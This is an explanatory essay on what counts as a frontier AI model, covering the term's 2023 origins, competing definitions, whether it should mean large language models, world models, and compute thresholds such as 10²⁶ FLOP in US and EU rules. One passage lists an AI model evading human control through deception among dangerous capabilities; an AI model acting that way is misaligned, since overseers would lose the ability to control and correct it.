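# What counts as a frontier AI model, and whether the term should be tied to large language models

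## What does "frontier AI model" mean?

A frontier AI model is an artificial intelligence model that is among the most advanced of its time. Policy researchers, governments and AI companies all took up the term within a few months in 2023, and lawmakers have since attached safety duties to it. Most people who use it have in mind large language models, which are trained chiefly to predict text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People disagree about whether the term should mean only those models, and the answer affects how to treat advanced models that drive cars, read medical scans or design proteins.

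### The basic terms

In AI, a model is a large mathematical function that takes an input, such as a question, a photograph or a stretch of DNA, and returns an output, such as an answer, a label or a predicted sequence. The output for a given input depends on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers that the UK government's 2023 discussion paper *Frontier AI* likened to dials. Training is the process of setting these weights. Usually, software runs the model on examples, measures the error, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller, and repeats this with more examples.

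Developers train language models in two phases. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word of a text, across millions or billions of documents. Its guesses start out random and improve. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller, carefully chosen set of data to adapt this general text predictor to a specialised task or steer its behaviour towards what they want.

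Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. People often confuse this with FLOPS, with a capital S, which usually means operations per second. A machine that performed a billion billion operations every second would need about three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Some laws now set thresholds in FLOP.

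A narrow model does one task or a small family of tasks, however well it does them. Examples include a chess program and a model that sorts customer reviews into happy and unhappy ones. What a narrow model has learned does not automatically carry over to other tasks. A general-purpose model can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many different uses. The last two labels overlap heavily, but Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains that "general-purpose" emphasizes a model's range of abilities, while "foundation" emphasizes its place in a supply chain, where other firms build on top of it. "Frontier" adds a comparison with other existing models, so a general-purpose model stops being a frontier model once enough better models arrive, even though it is still general-purpose.

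Writers do not always keep to these distinctions. The literature review *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* lists "foundation model", "generative AI" and "frontier AI" among terms people often use interchangeably.

### Where the term came from

"Frontier" has been used as an adjective for leading-edge research since at least 1955, the date of an Oxford English Dictionary example about guided missiles. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023) searched news and academic databases for the phrase "frontier AI" and found the first clear uses around 2018, quite a few of them in Chinese news reports. These uses were neutral or hopeful in tone. A 2019 Chinese paper on finance included expert systems among the "frontier artificial intelligence technologies". Expert systems are programs built on hand-written rules, a technique that was already decades old, so the phrase had no settled technical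 meaning.

The term "frontier AI" acquired several meanings in 2023. On 6 July, 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies published a white paper on how governments might regulate what they called frontier AI. Later that month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The UK government had announced £100 million for a "Foundation Model Taskforce" in April, and by September it had renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November it hosted an international summit on the safety of frontier AI at Bletchley Park.

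Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI who took part in the summit, wrote at the time that OpenAI had coined the term and that the government was letting industry set the agenda. The claim that OpenAI coined it looks too strong. The phrase was in use before 2023, Toby Shevlane and colleagues had defined it in a paper a few weeks before the July one, and only a handful of the 24 authors had ties to OpenAI. But the leading companies quickly adopted the word and put it in the name of their own forum.

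### The main definitions

The usual starting point is the July 2023 white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues). It defines a frontier AI model as a highly capable foundation model that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Its examples of such capabilities include enabling a non-expert to make a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and evading human control through deception.

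The word "could" matters because many of the precautions the group proposed apply before anyone knows what a model can do. A definition limited to models with proven dangers would take effect too late for those precautions. The group did not think any model then in use had crossed the threshold, but it advised regulators to assume that the next generation of leading models might. Some members preferred to define frontier development as any development that aims at new and broad capabilities, for instance by using more training compute than any model already on the market. Under that definition, regulators would not have to judge how dangerous a model is before deciding whether the rules apply to it.

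The authors conceded that their definition was too loosely worded for a statute, and they tried to tighten it in an appendix. They wanted a test that a developer could apply before training a model, but they had difficulty with each part of the definition.

An expert regulator could define danger by keeping a list of dangerous capabilities, but the list might grow over the years until it burdened harmless work. A legislature could instead name factors to weigh, such as the scale and probability of harm, but these would be very hard to estimate and people would dispute the estimates. The term "foundation model" is also vague. Web text is clearly broad data and weather records clearly are not, and a model that only generates music has a much narrower range of uses than one that handles language, but there is no obvious place to draw the line between such cases. The simplest proxy for which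 planned models could turn out dangerous was a compute threshold. The paper tentatively suggested 10²⁶ FLOP, which at the time cost roughly $100 million or more, but better algorithms would steadily make that threshold less reliable. The paper also considered regulating any model expected to outperform the best one already shown to be safe, but a new model might use less compute and still be riskier because of a better algorithm or better data. According to the paper, none of these approaches seemed "fully satisfying".

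The Frontier Model Forum's launch announcement, published by Google as *Frontier Model Forum*, defines frontier models as very large machine-learning models that can perform many kinds of task and that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". The definition does not mention danger. The founders almost certainly meant it to cover some existing models, because they opened membership only to organisations that already develop and deploy frontier models. Read literally, however, it excludes every existing model, since no model can exceed a group that includes it.

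The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) introduction defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can handle many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The word "match" brings today's most advanced models into the definition, along with any that surpass them. When the government renamed its taskforce in September, it was still using a definition based on dangerous capabilities, close to that of Anderljung and colleagues.

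At a second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the voluntary promises in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and more organisations had joined by February 2025. The text, which the Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces under the same title, repeats the UK definition from the first summit almost word for word, except that it uses the phrase "models or systems".

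### Three ingredients

These definitions combine three separate ideas: how a model ranks against the best models of its day, how general it is, and how dangerous it might be.

| Definition | Rank | Generality | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | "Highly capable"; advancing the state of the art serves as a first indicator | Foundation model | Could pose severe risks to public safety |
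| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | Exceeds the most advanced existing models | Wide variety of tasks | Not required |
| UK summit, 2023 | Matches or exceeds today's most advanced models | General-purpose, wide variety of tasks | Not required |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Matches or exceeds the most advanced models | General-purpose, wide variety of tasks | Not required |

Policymakers now often combine all three. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado describes the term as a label for the few general-purpose models that are both very capable and unusually risky. Maldonado includes mass deaths and damage on the scale of a billion dollars among the possible harms, and says that three US states and the European Union have laws on the most capable models.

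Every row of the table includes generality, and none mentions language or a particular architecture, meaning the design of a model's computation. The UK government said in its discussion paper that frontier AI in 2023 consisted primarily of large language models, but that frontier systems, then or later, might use some other technology. Anderljung and colleagues came closest to naming a design. They suggested in their appendix that a regulator could identify foundation models from a list of architectures or behaviours, and gave "transformer-based language models" as a sample entry. (A transformer is the design most language models use.) They offered the list as a practical shortcut for recognising breadth, but did not adopt it.

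A narrow model can be dangerous without ranking beside the leading general-purpose models of its day. In an experiment that Anderljung and colleagues cite, researchers used a drug-discovery system to search for the most toxic molecules. It produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted to be as deadly or deadlier. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately excluded this system from their definition. They argued that more targeted laws suit such cases better, because someone who builds a model to maximise toxicity intends the harm or at least foresees it, and that legislators should urgently close any gaps in those laws. But their definition does include a foundation model that someone could fine-tune to become severely dangerous in a single narrow field.

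The UK government instead excluded narrow models from its definition of frontier AI but included some of them in the scope of its summit. It wrote that the most dangerous capabilities lay at the frontier of general-purpose AI and, in some cases, in "specific narrow AI which can hold potentially dangerous capabilities". A diagram in the discussion paper put two groups in scope: frontier AI, with cutting-edge language models as the example, and "Narrow AI with dangerous capabilities (e.g. AI models for bioengineering)". Low-risk narrow systems and foundation models behind the frontier were out of scope. The government's stated reason for this scope was that nobody could know how narrow or general the riskiest future systems would be.

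The summit covered dangerous narrow models, but the government never called them frontier models, a distinction that is easy to misreport. Its discussion paper on frontier AI left out AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and the image generator DALL·E 3, because neither could perform as wide a variety of tasks as frontier models. This approach seems sensible because it lets a government decide that a model needs attention without first deciding that it is a frontier model.

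### Objections to the word itself

Gina Helfrich argues in *The harms of terminology* (2024) that the term "frontier AI" is harmful and that people should reject it. Helfrich manages the Centre for Technomoral Futures at the Edinburgh Futures Institute, and the article appeared in the journal *AI and Ethics*.

Other critics have attacked the metaphor and the priorities that come with it, including Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier in *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024), published on Schneier on Security. They cite the historian Frederick Jackson Turner, who in 1893 explained the American character by westward expansion, and note that Americans have generally acknowledged how disastrous that expansion was only in the past thirty years or so. In their view, a technology industry that describes itself as working on a frontier romanticises conquest and gives itself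 licence to exploit.

Stilgoe and the roboticist Noel Sharkey both make the complaint about priorities. According to Making Science Public, Sharkey argued that searching for risks that may never exist distracts from AI systems already used in policing, job interviews and airport surveillance, many of which are inaccurate and prejudiced. Such systems can do serious harm without being close to the frontier under the definitions above.

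The best reply is that the category serves a purpose that no similar term does. The forum post *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts* calls "frontier AI" very helpful for discussing the most advanced models at a given moment, but adds that AI governance should not deal with those models alone. People have had the least time to study the newest and most capable models, which is a reason to examine them first, whatever one thinks of the frontier metaphor. People can also use the category without ignoring other models. Anderljung and colleagues called the risks of existing systems urgent and presented frontier regulation as one part of a wider policy. On the charge of speculation, Seth Lazar's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025) defends thinking ahead about the effects of frontier systems, as long as this is done with humility and limited to futures that people can reasonably understand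 from what they know now.

That answers the complaint about priorities better than the one about the word. A legislature that objected to the metaphor could instead write "the most capable general-purpose models," which would cover much the same group without evoking the Wild West. It would still have to decide how to measure capability and how general a model must be to qualify.

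## Are today's leading models large language models?

A legislature that found capability hard to measure might instead define frontier AI as the most advanced large language models. That would match common usage, and Anthropic calls its leading model a large language model. Whether the definition would be a good one depends on what "large language model" means. People use the term loosely to refer to a model's design, how developers train it, the data it handles and the job it does.

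### What the name describes

Besides its architecture, a model has a training goal, a modality and a use. The training goal is what training rewards, such as guessing the next word correctly. The modality is the kind of data the model takes in or produces, and the use is the job people give it. Developers can often change one of these without changing the others. The term "large language model" specifies a modality (text) and a training goal (predicting text). It does not specify an architecture, and it barely specifies a use, now that people use language models to write software, search the web and direct robots.

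Transformers can process data other than language, though many people treat "transformer" and "large language model" as synonyms because nearly all the famous language models have been transformers. Transformers rely on attention, which in a language model means comparing each token (a word or piece of a word) with the earlier ones and drawing most heavily on those that seem relevant. The ESM models apply attention to proteins and learn by filling in hidden parts of the protein sequence. Nvidia's Cosmos 3, a model for robotics released in June 2026, joins two transformers, one that predicts the next token and one that generates images, video and sound.

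A language model does not have to rely on attention alone. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* that the number of comparisons attention makes grows with the square of the text's length, so a document ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many. A model that uses attention must also store a record of every earlier token while it writes. State-space models avoid both problems by keeping a fixed-size summary, which they update as each token arrives, but they cannot look up an individual earlier token.

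Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a language model that combines attention layers with state-space layers of a type called Mamba. Nvidia pre-trained it on 20 trillion tokens of text. It roughly matched the accuracy of three large open models from China on reasoning and agent tasks, while generating text 1.6 to 5.9 times as fast. Tan and colleagues catalogued 59 releases from 14 families of language models and found that designs were diversifying. They also compared 11 of the strongest models with public weights, where attention, which looks up earlier tokens directly, still played a part. State-space layers therefore seem to have supplemented attention in the strongest open models without replacing it.

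Diffusion, the method behind many image generators, changes how a model writes text. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes retraining a finished model from the Gemma 4 family to write by diffusion. During training, software replaces anywhere from none to all of the tokens in a passage with random ones, and the model learns to recover the originals. To write, the model starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block about 12 times on average. It produces roughly 1,500 tokens a second on a single high-end chip, but with some loss of quality. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, recommend the ordinary Gemma 4 to anyone who needs the best output.

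DiffusionGemma is a transformer that started from Gemma 4's weights, but its training goal changed from predicting the next token to restoring corrupted text. SiliconANGLE's *Google open-sources speedy DiffusionGemma text diffusion model* (2026) still introduced it as a large language model. That seems right, since both goals amount to predicting text, but a legal definition limited to models that predict the *next* token would exclude it.

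| Model | Architecture | Training goal | Modality | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | State-space layers and attention | Predict the next token | Text | Long tasks carried out by software agents |
| DiffusionGemma | Transformer | Restore corrupted text | Text, plus images as input | Fast text generation |
| ESM protein models | Transformer | Restore hidden parts of proteins | Proteins | Biological research |
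| Cosmos 3 | Two linked transformers | Predict the next token; generate by diffusion | Text, images, video, sound, actions | Robotics and simulation |

### What the leading models are made of

The strongest publicly available models in late 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with two levels of safeguards. Their *System Card* (2026) calls the model Anthropic's "latest and most capable large language model". Anthropic trained it on material from the internet, other public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. It outputs only text but accepts other kinds of input too, and *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's page for the model's successor, mentions detailed images and PDFs among the inputs.

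OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also accepts images, and the safety tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) include forbidden requests that combine images with text. Google mixes modalities from the start of training. The pre-training data for its 2025 model Gemini 3 Pro included text, code, images, audio and video, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*. *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025) had already reported a model that could process up to three hours of video. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) calls a newer Gemini model Google's "latest frontier model".

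"Large language model" therefore fits Claude better than it fits Gemini. The range of outputs is growing too. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni* advertises a model that can create "anything from anything", beginning with video. The company's *Model cards* index lists Gemini Omni with the main Gemini models, and its dedicated image, music and video generators in a separate group.

The training goal has also become harder to define, because developers now add a lot of reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This doesn't require existing text for the model to match. OpenAI says its reasoning models learn this way to think at length before they answer, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits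 reinforcement learning alongside pre-training and alignment work.

The share of total training that is reinforcement learning is not public for these models. OpenAI and Anthropic describe their training in their system cards without giving the share, and Nvidia describes the steps in more detail but not their relative size. Nvidia pre-trained Nemotron 3 Ultra, fine-tuned it on curated examples, and then used reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, safety, chat and agent tasks. It also trained more than ten specialist "teacher" models and used them to give the main model token-by-token guidance on its own attempts, a form of distillation.

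The missing figure is a problem for anyone who wants to write "trained chiefly to predict text" into a law. If a developer used more computation for reinforcement learning than for pre-training, its model might no longer meet that definition, even though it was at least as capable as before, and outsiders could not easily check. In practice, people seem to use "large language model" for any model that began as a text predictor, whatever its developer did to it afterwards.

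### Reasons to tie the term to language models

As far as outsiders can tell, the largest training runs have produced language models, or models that combine language with images and sound. A rule about language models would therefore cover the projects for which companies use the most computation.

Text also covers an unusually broad range of subjects. People have written down much of what they know about law, chemistry, medicine and programming, and a model cannot predict this writing well without learning much of its content. The same model can then take instructions in ordinary language on any of these subjects. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 leads on most of its internal and partner benchmarks in the life sciences, including protein design and organic chemistry. Models trained only on images, driving data or protein sequences have not shown a comparable range of abilities.

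Models that produce only text can still build software and direct machines, because text includes computer code and commands. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can build interactive 3D worlds and simulations in code and manipulate environments in robotics. Google DeepMind (2026) built Gemini Robotics-ER 2, which helps robots reason about space and movement, on the general-purpose Gemini 3.5 Flash. It takes in text, images, video and audio, and returns text.

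Language models can also make specialist models. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, with only high-level human input, trained a model 100 times smaller than one recently published in *Science* that also outperformed it. This is a single result from the developer, but it strengthens the argument for watching language models first. If they can produce capable specialist models on request, safeguards on a few leading language models also cover one route to dangerous specialist models.

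The remaining argument for tying the term to language models is legal certainty. A hospital that trains a classifier for X-rays would know that a law on language models did not apply to it, without running capability tests or hiring a lawyer to interpret "general-purpose". Anderljung and colleagues saw some value in this when they suggested that a regulator might keep a list of architectures or behaviours to help it identify foundation models. This seems to me the weakest argument for the tie, though, because developers at the boundary, such as a company training a model on video, speech and text together, would get no clear answer.

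### Reasons against the tie

Stanford researchers faced a similar choice when they introduced the term "foundation model" in 2021. They rejected "large language model" as too narrow because the models they had in mind did not deal only with language. They also rejected "self-supervised model", which would have tied the name to a training goal. Later changes in models' inputs, outputs and training have supported both decisions.

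A narrow term causes more problems in a law than in a research paper. If another technology overtook language models, duties tied to language models would still apply to models that were no longer the most important, but would not cover the new leading models until the legislature acted.

Developers could also avoid the label without lying. Google DeepMind calls Gemini Robotics-ER 2 a "Vision-Language-Model", and O'Donoghue and Flennerhag contrast DiffusionGemma with "typical autoregressive Large Language Models", meaning those that write one token at a time. These are accurate technical descriptions, and nothing suggests that Google chose them to escape regulation, but a company that wanted to do so could use similar ones. Changing the model itself can also take relatively little training. The DiffusionGemma team used less than 10% as many tokens to convert the original model as had been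 used to train it. The law could still cover the original if it applied to models during training and not only on release.

Lawmakers could define a language model by its function, as any model that accepts and produces ordinary language. This would make it harder to evade the law by relabelling a model. But the definition would also cover a huge number of modest chatbots and voice assistants, and it would still miss a powerful model that acted on the world without producing language.

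### World models and LeCun's alternative

The most prominent candidate to replace language models is the world model, which predicts how an environment will change, often in response to an action. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, set out a programme for building such models in a 2022 position paper. He argues that intelligence requires a predictive model of the world, and that systems trained only on text cannot predict events in the world outside text.

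LeCun's proposed design is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder summarises an observation, such as a video frame, as a list of numbers called an embedding. A predictor then estimates the embedding of the next observation from the current one and an action. Training reduces the error between the predicted embedding and the real one. Because the model doesn't have to generate the next frame, it doesn't need to predict details such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

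The results so far are promising but limited. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, set records in video understanding and could control robots in unfamiliar surroundings without further training there. Meta's IntPhys 2 test shows pairs of videos, one of which breaks the laws of physics. Humans score close to 100%, while V-JEPA 2 did little better than chance in many conditions. In March 2026, LeCun and colleagues introduced LeWorldModel, which learns directly from raw pixels with a simpler training procedure. LeCun's new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, raised more than $1 billion that month, which shows that investors take the programme seriously but not that it works.

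Other developers build world models that do generate what comes next. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (August 2025) turns a text prompt into a realistic scene that a user can explore in real time. Waymo adapted it in February 2026 to simulate rare hazards for its driverless cars. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon and Genie 4 AI Models* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reported the release of a successor in October. These models may well be the best of their kind, but their range is much narrower than that of Gemini or Claude, and Google DeepMind's website lists Genie under "Specialized models".

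Language models have improved at tasks that might be expected to be hard for them if LeCun is right. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player must work out by playing. This does not refute LeCun, because simple games are very different from the physical world. His complaint about text-only training also applies less and less to the leading models, since their developers have added images, audio and video. The added data helps language models as a technology, but it weakens "language model" as a legal category because some of the progress comes from data that is not language.

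World models and language models also overlap. The term "world model" describes what a model predicts rather than its architecture, and Cosmos 3 combines next-token prediction with simulation in one system. If a descendant of Cosmos 3 became the most capable general-purpose model, lawyers could dispute whether it was a language model. As of December 2026, no world model rivals the leading language models in generality.

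### Necessary or sufficient?

A model can be a language model without being a frontier model. DiffusionGemma, in compressed form, fits in 18 gigabytes of memory on a high-end consumer graphics card, and its developers rank its output below that of another small Google model. Even Nemotron 3 Ultra used a modest amount of compute in pre-training. A common rule of thumb allows six floating-point operations (FLOP) for each active parameter (a weight the model uses for a given token) and each token of training data. With 55 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens, that gives about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a fifteenth of the 10²⁶ that Anderljung and colleagues tentatively suggested as a threshold. Anyone who ties the term to language models still needs a second test to pick out the leading ones, and that test will decide most cases.

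It is less clear whether a frontier model must be a language model. The requirement roughly fits the models of late 2026, since the leading general-purpose ones all handle language and owe much of their breadth to it. But the reasons for regulating them do not depend on language. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A model that learned to do this from video and reinforcement learning would be just as dangerous.

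## Can training compute define the frontier?

A rule based on training compute avoids the dispute about language models because it covers any model trained with more than a set number of operations, regardless of its training data or use. Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have written such thresholds into their rules. For a few years the test identified the most advanced models fairly well, but by late 2026 it had become less reliable.

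### Why lawmakers chose compute

Training compute is appealing as a measure in large part because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts. Some precautions, such as protecting a model from theft during training, have to begin before anyone can test the model. Heim and Koessler point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that a leading training run often needs tens of thousands of chips, so companies have to plan it carefully anyway.

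Outsiders can also check the figure, because a cloud company can see how many chips a customer used, and for how long, without seeing the customer's code or data. Even Hooker (2024), a leading critic of these rules, accepts in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that counting operations has an advantage over counting chips, because the number of operations stays the same when hardware gets faster.

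Training compute can help define the frontier only if it is related to a model's ability. Researchers have found regularities, called scaling laws, that connect the two. As developers add compute, data, and parameters (weights), the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, falls along a fairly smooth curve.

Performance on practical tasks usually improves as loss falls, but less smoothly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, gives the example of GPT-3. Early versions scored close to zero on arithmetic, but performance jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Jumps like this make it hard to predict what a model trained with a given amount of compute will be able to do. They are also a reason to give the most scrutiny to training runs larger than any before.

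Finally, compute costs money. A high enough line leaves out universities and small companies without any need for a special exemption.

### Estimating training compute

In its simplest form, the rule of thumb behind the earlier estimate for Nemotron 3 Ultra is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

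The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act include some worked examples, which the trade news site PPC Land describes. One is a small language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

A model at 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 1,300 times as much. Leading models in early 2025 seem to have learned from around 15 trillion tokens, according to Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. With that much data, a model would reach the line at about 1.1 trillion parameters:

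6 × (1.1 × 10¹²) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP

The formula assumes that the model uses every parameter once for each token. This is roughly true of an ordinary transformer reading text of moderate length, but the formula overestimates compute for some other designs and underestimates it for others. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. If it has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 100 billion for each token, entering the full trillion gives an answer ten times too high. Hooker complained that no policy said how to count such models, which were already among the strongest in use. A convolutional network, a common design for image recognition, applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so it can perform far more than six operations per parameter for each image. The formula also leaves out the comparisons that attention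 makes between tokens, which require a lot of compute for long documents and video.

The alternative is to start from the hardware:

C ≈ number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, running at its peak of 312 trillion operations per second for a week, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Real training is slower. In another of the Commission's examples, a developer used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's newer H100s to train a model with 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or about half the chip's peak speed. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 57 million chip-hours, or 25,000 chips for 95 days. This method works for any architecture because it counts the operations the chips performed.

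Lawmakers must still decide which computation to count. Heim and Koessler recommended counting pre-training alone. Fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the total in 2024, and measuring it again for every adapted version of a model would have been a lot of work for little gain. The AI Act's preamble instead includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The European approach suits current models better, because counting only pre-training would leave out reinforcement learning, whose share of the total is not public.

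People outside the companies often don't know a model's parameter count or how many chip-hours its training took. In those cases, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, infers training compute from benchmark scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Such estimates are accurate enough to show a trend, but not to determine whether a model near a legal compute threshold is above or below it.

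### The 10²⁶ line in American law

In October 2023, three months after Anderljung and colleagues suggested a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, President Joe Biden used the same number in Executive Order 14110, which set reporting requirements for developers of what it called dual-use foundation models.

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the order defined these models twice. The first definition required broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters, usefulness in a wide range of contexts, and high performance (or the potential for it after easy modification) at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A company could have disputed nearly every part of that, so the order used a second, temporary definition for the reporting duties. Until the Department of Commerce wrote its own technical conditions, the duties would cover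 any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

The placeholder threshold was much easier to apply, but it no longer considered how broad or dangerous a model was. Companies with models above the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of tests that tried to make the model misbehave. By July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model that large. President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

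California's legislature started from the same number. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models, in February 2024. The version that the state senate passed in May covered a model if it met either of two conditions:

- its developer trained it with more than 10²⁶ operations; or
- its developer used enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform at least as well, on common benchmarks, as a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024.

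The second condition would have widened the class to include later models that reached the same ability with less compute, which would have kept the law from going out of date as training methods improved.

Critics said the bill would stifle innovation, and the state assembly amended it repeatedly. The final text removed the performance condition and narrowed the class by adding a cost floor, so a model had to exceed 10²⁶ operations *and* cost more than $100 million to train at average cloud prices. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds, but only the legislature could have changed the cost floors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

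Four invented models show the difference:

| Model | Bare 10²⁶ line | SB 1047, May 2024 | SB 1047, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, $150 million | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Chatbot, 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, $60 million | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Chatbot, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as able as a 2024 model above the line | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Video generator, 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, $150 million | Covered | Covered | Covered |

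The two versions would have diverged quickly, because the May text in effect set a compute threshold that falls over time and the final text set one that rises. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research which found that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. If both trends held for three years from 2024, a model would need only about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match the 2024 standard, while $100 million would buy nearly three times as much compute as in 2024.

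The cost floor may have excluded some models from the start. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* puts the cost of a 10²⁶ run in 2024 above $100 million, in which case the floor excluded nothing at first. But Heim and Koessler put it at about $70 million, assuming an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call rather optimistic. At that price, the 57 million chip-hours implied by the Commission's example would cost about $102 million. The law might therefore have covered a developer that used its chips inefficiently but not a more efficient one that trained an identical model.

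### How many models would a fixed line catch?

Developers keep training larger models, so more of them exceed a fixed compute threshold every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, tried to forecast how many will. They first projected that the world's total compute for AI would grow about fourfold a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. Then they divided that share among models of different sizes based on the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used roughly 90% of training compute. They ran the simulation 1,000 times to get a range.

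*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count: A Forecast to 2028* (2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 will exceed 10²⁶, each with 90% confidence. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) made a similar forecast by a different method.

| Count | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
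|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's list, to mid-2025 | 33 | 2 with published estimates |
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| Epoch AI's forecast, start of 2027 | – | About 30 (10–80 across scenarios) |
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Epoch AI's list is its latest model-by-model count, and it fits the forecast for 10²⁵ FLOP reasonably well, given that half of 2025 was still to come. The list is less informative about 10²⁶. Only xAI's Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have listed estimates above that line, and Epoch AI labels the Claude figure speculative. Several other leading models have no estimate. By July 2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

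Kumar and Manning also considered a relative threshold, which moves with the largest model. For example, a regulator might announce that for the next three months its rules will apply to any new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest model so far. The median forecast is that this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, which is steady enough for a regulator to plan its staffing.

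That steadiness comes partly from the forecast's assumption that compute will continue to spread across model sizes in the same way. The actual numbers for 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11. A relative line is also closer to the ordinary meaning of "frontier", but it depends on the size of the largest run, which a rival may keep secret. A developer planning a run of several months also cannot be sure where the line will be when the run finishes.

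Hooker proposes another moving threshold, set at a percentile of the models released that year and based on an index of several measures instead of compute alone. Cohere, the AI developer whose research lab Hooker headed, also called for dynamic thresholds in *The Limits of Thresholds*. But the release of many small models would lower a percentile threshold even if the top models stayed the same.

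### What compute misses

Regulators use compute thresholds to identify risky models, but compute is only loosely related to loss, loss to capability, and capability to risk. Even Heim and Koessler, who favour thresholds, call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Hooker gives the example of two models with the same training compute, which can differ greatly in danger if only one has had safety training. The danger also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

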